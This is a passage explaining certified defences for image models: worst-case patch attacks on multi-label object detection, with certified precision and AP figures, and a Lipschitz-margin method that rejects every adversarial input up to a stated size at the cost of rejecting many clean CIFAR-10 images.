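| Certified measure | Patch placed to add labels | Patch placed to remove labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 25% recall | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Precision at 50% recall | 62.1 | 58.2 |
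| Precision at 75% recall | 33.1 | 27.2 |
| AP | 49.5 | 46.0 |

Attacks that add labels are reported to be weaker, partly because recall ignores false positives while both measures depend on misses. The difference therefore does not show that false labels do less harm. At 25% recall, adding labels was slightly more damaging.

The calculation also takes into account that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a patch at the bottom left could hide a dog and a bicycle, and one near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes has a guarantee on its own, but one patch cannot hide them all, so certified recall is at least one third. This raised certified AP from 41.8% to 44.9% when Jacob and colleagues combined the worst position for each error.

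With that combined limit, certified precision at 75% recall was 26.4%, compared with a precision of 87.8% on clean images at the same recall. An attacker might therefore be able to add nearly three false labels for every guaranteed one. The defence also increased the typical time per image from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds.

A guaranteed "person" label is much less useful to a car than a box. If ten pedestrians are in view and an attack hides nine, the label can still be correct because one remains visible.

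### Guarantees that cover only one error

A classifier can also handle an attack by refusing to classify the image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, guarantee that a classifier will reject every successful attack up to a stated size, but not that it will accept clean images.

Their method uses the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. As with the stable detectors described earlier, it needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change. An attack of size ε can change the margin by at most √2 × L × ε. To change the label, the attack must first use up the clean image's margin, and only what is left can build a margin for the wrong class:

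margin after attack ≤ √2 × L × ε − margin before attack

The program cannot measure the margin an image had before the attack, but that margin cannot be negative if the image was correctly classified. Rejecting every image with a margin up to √2 × L × ε therefore catches every successful attack within the limit. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.71, so the program accepts a clean image with a margin of 0.9 but rejects one with a margin of 0.6.

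Guarding against larger attacks means rejecting more clean images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is known, the program rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. It rejected all successful attacks at each size, but a program that rejected every image would do the same.

For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each image. With the VGG16 network, their programs rejected every attack in the main CIFAR-10 test, but the formal guarantee covered only about 62% to 83% of those attacks. At ε = 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training cut that rate to 32.2%, because it moved clean images further from the boundary between classes.

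An earlier method, CTT, gives the opposite guarantee. It never flags a clean image but may let attacks through. Zhang and colleagues say the choice depends on which error does more harm. Their suggested responses to a rejected image include human review for content moderation, a second identity check for access control and a safe stop for a car. Human review or a second check is a small burden if rejections are rare, but each wrongly rejected image could make a car stop needlessly.
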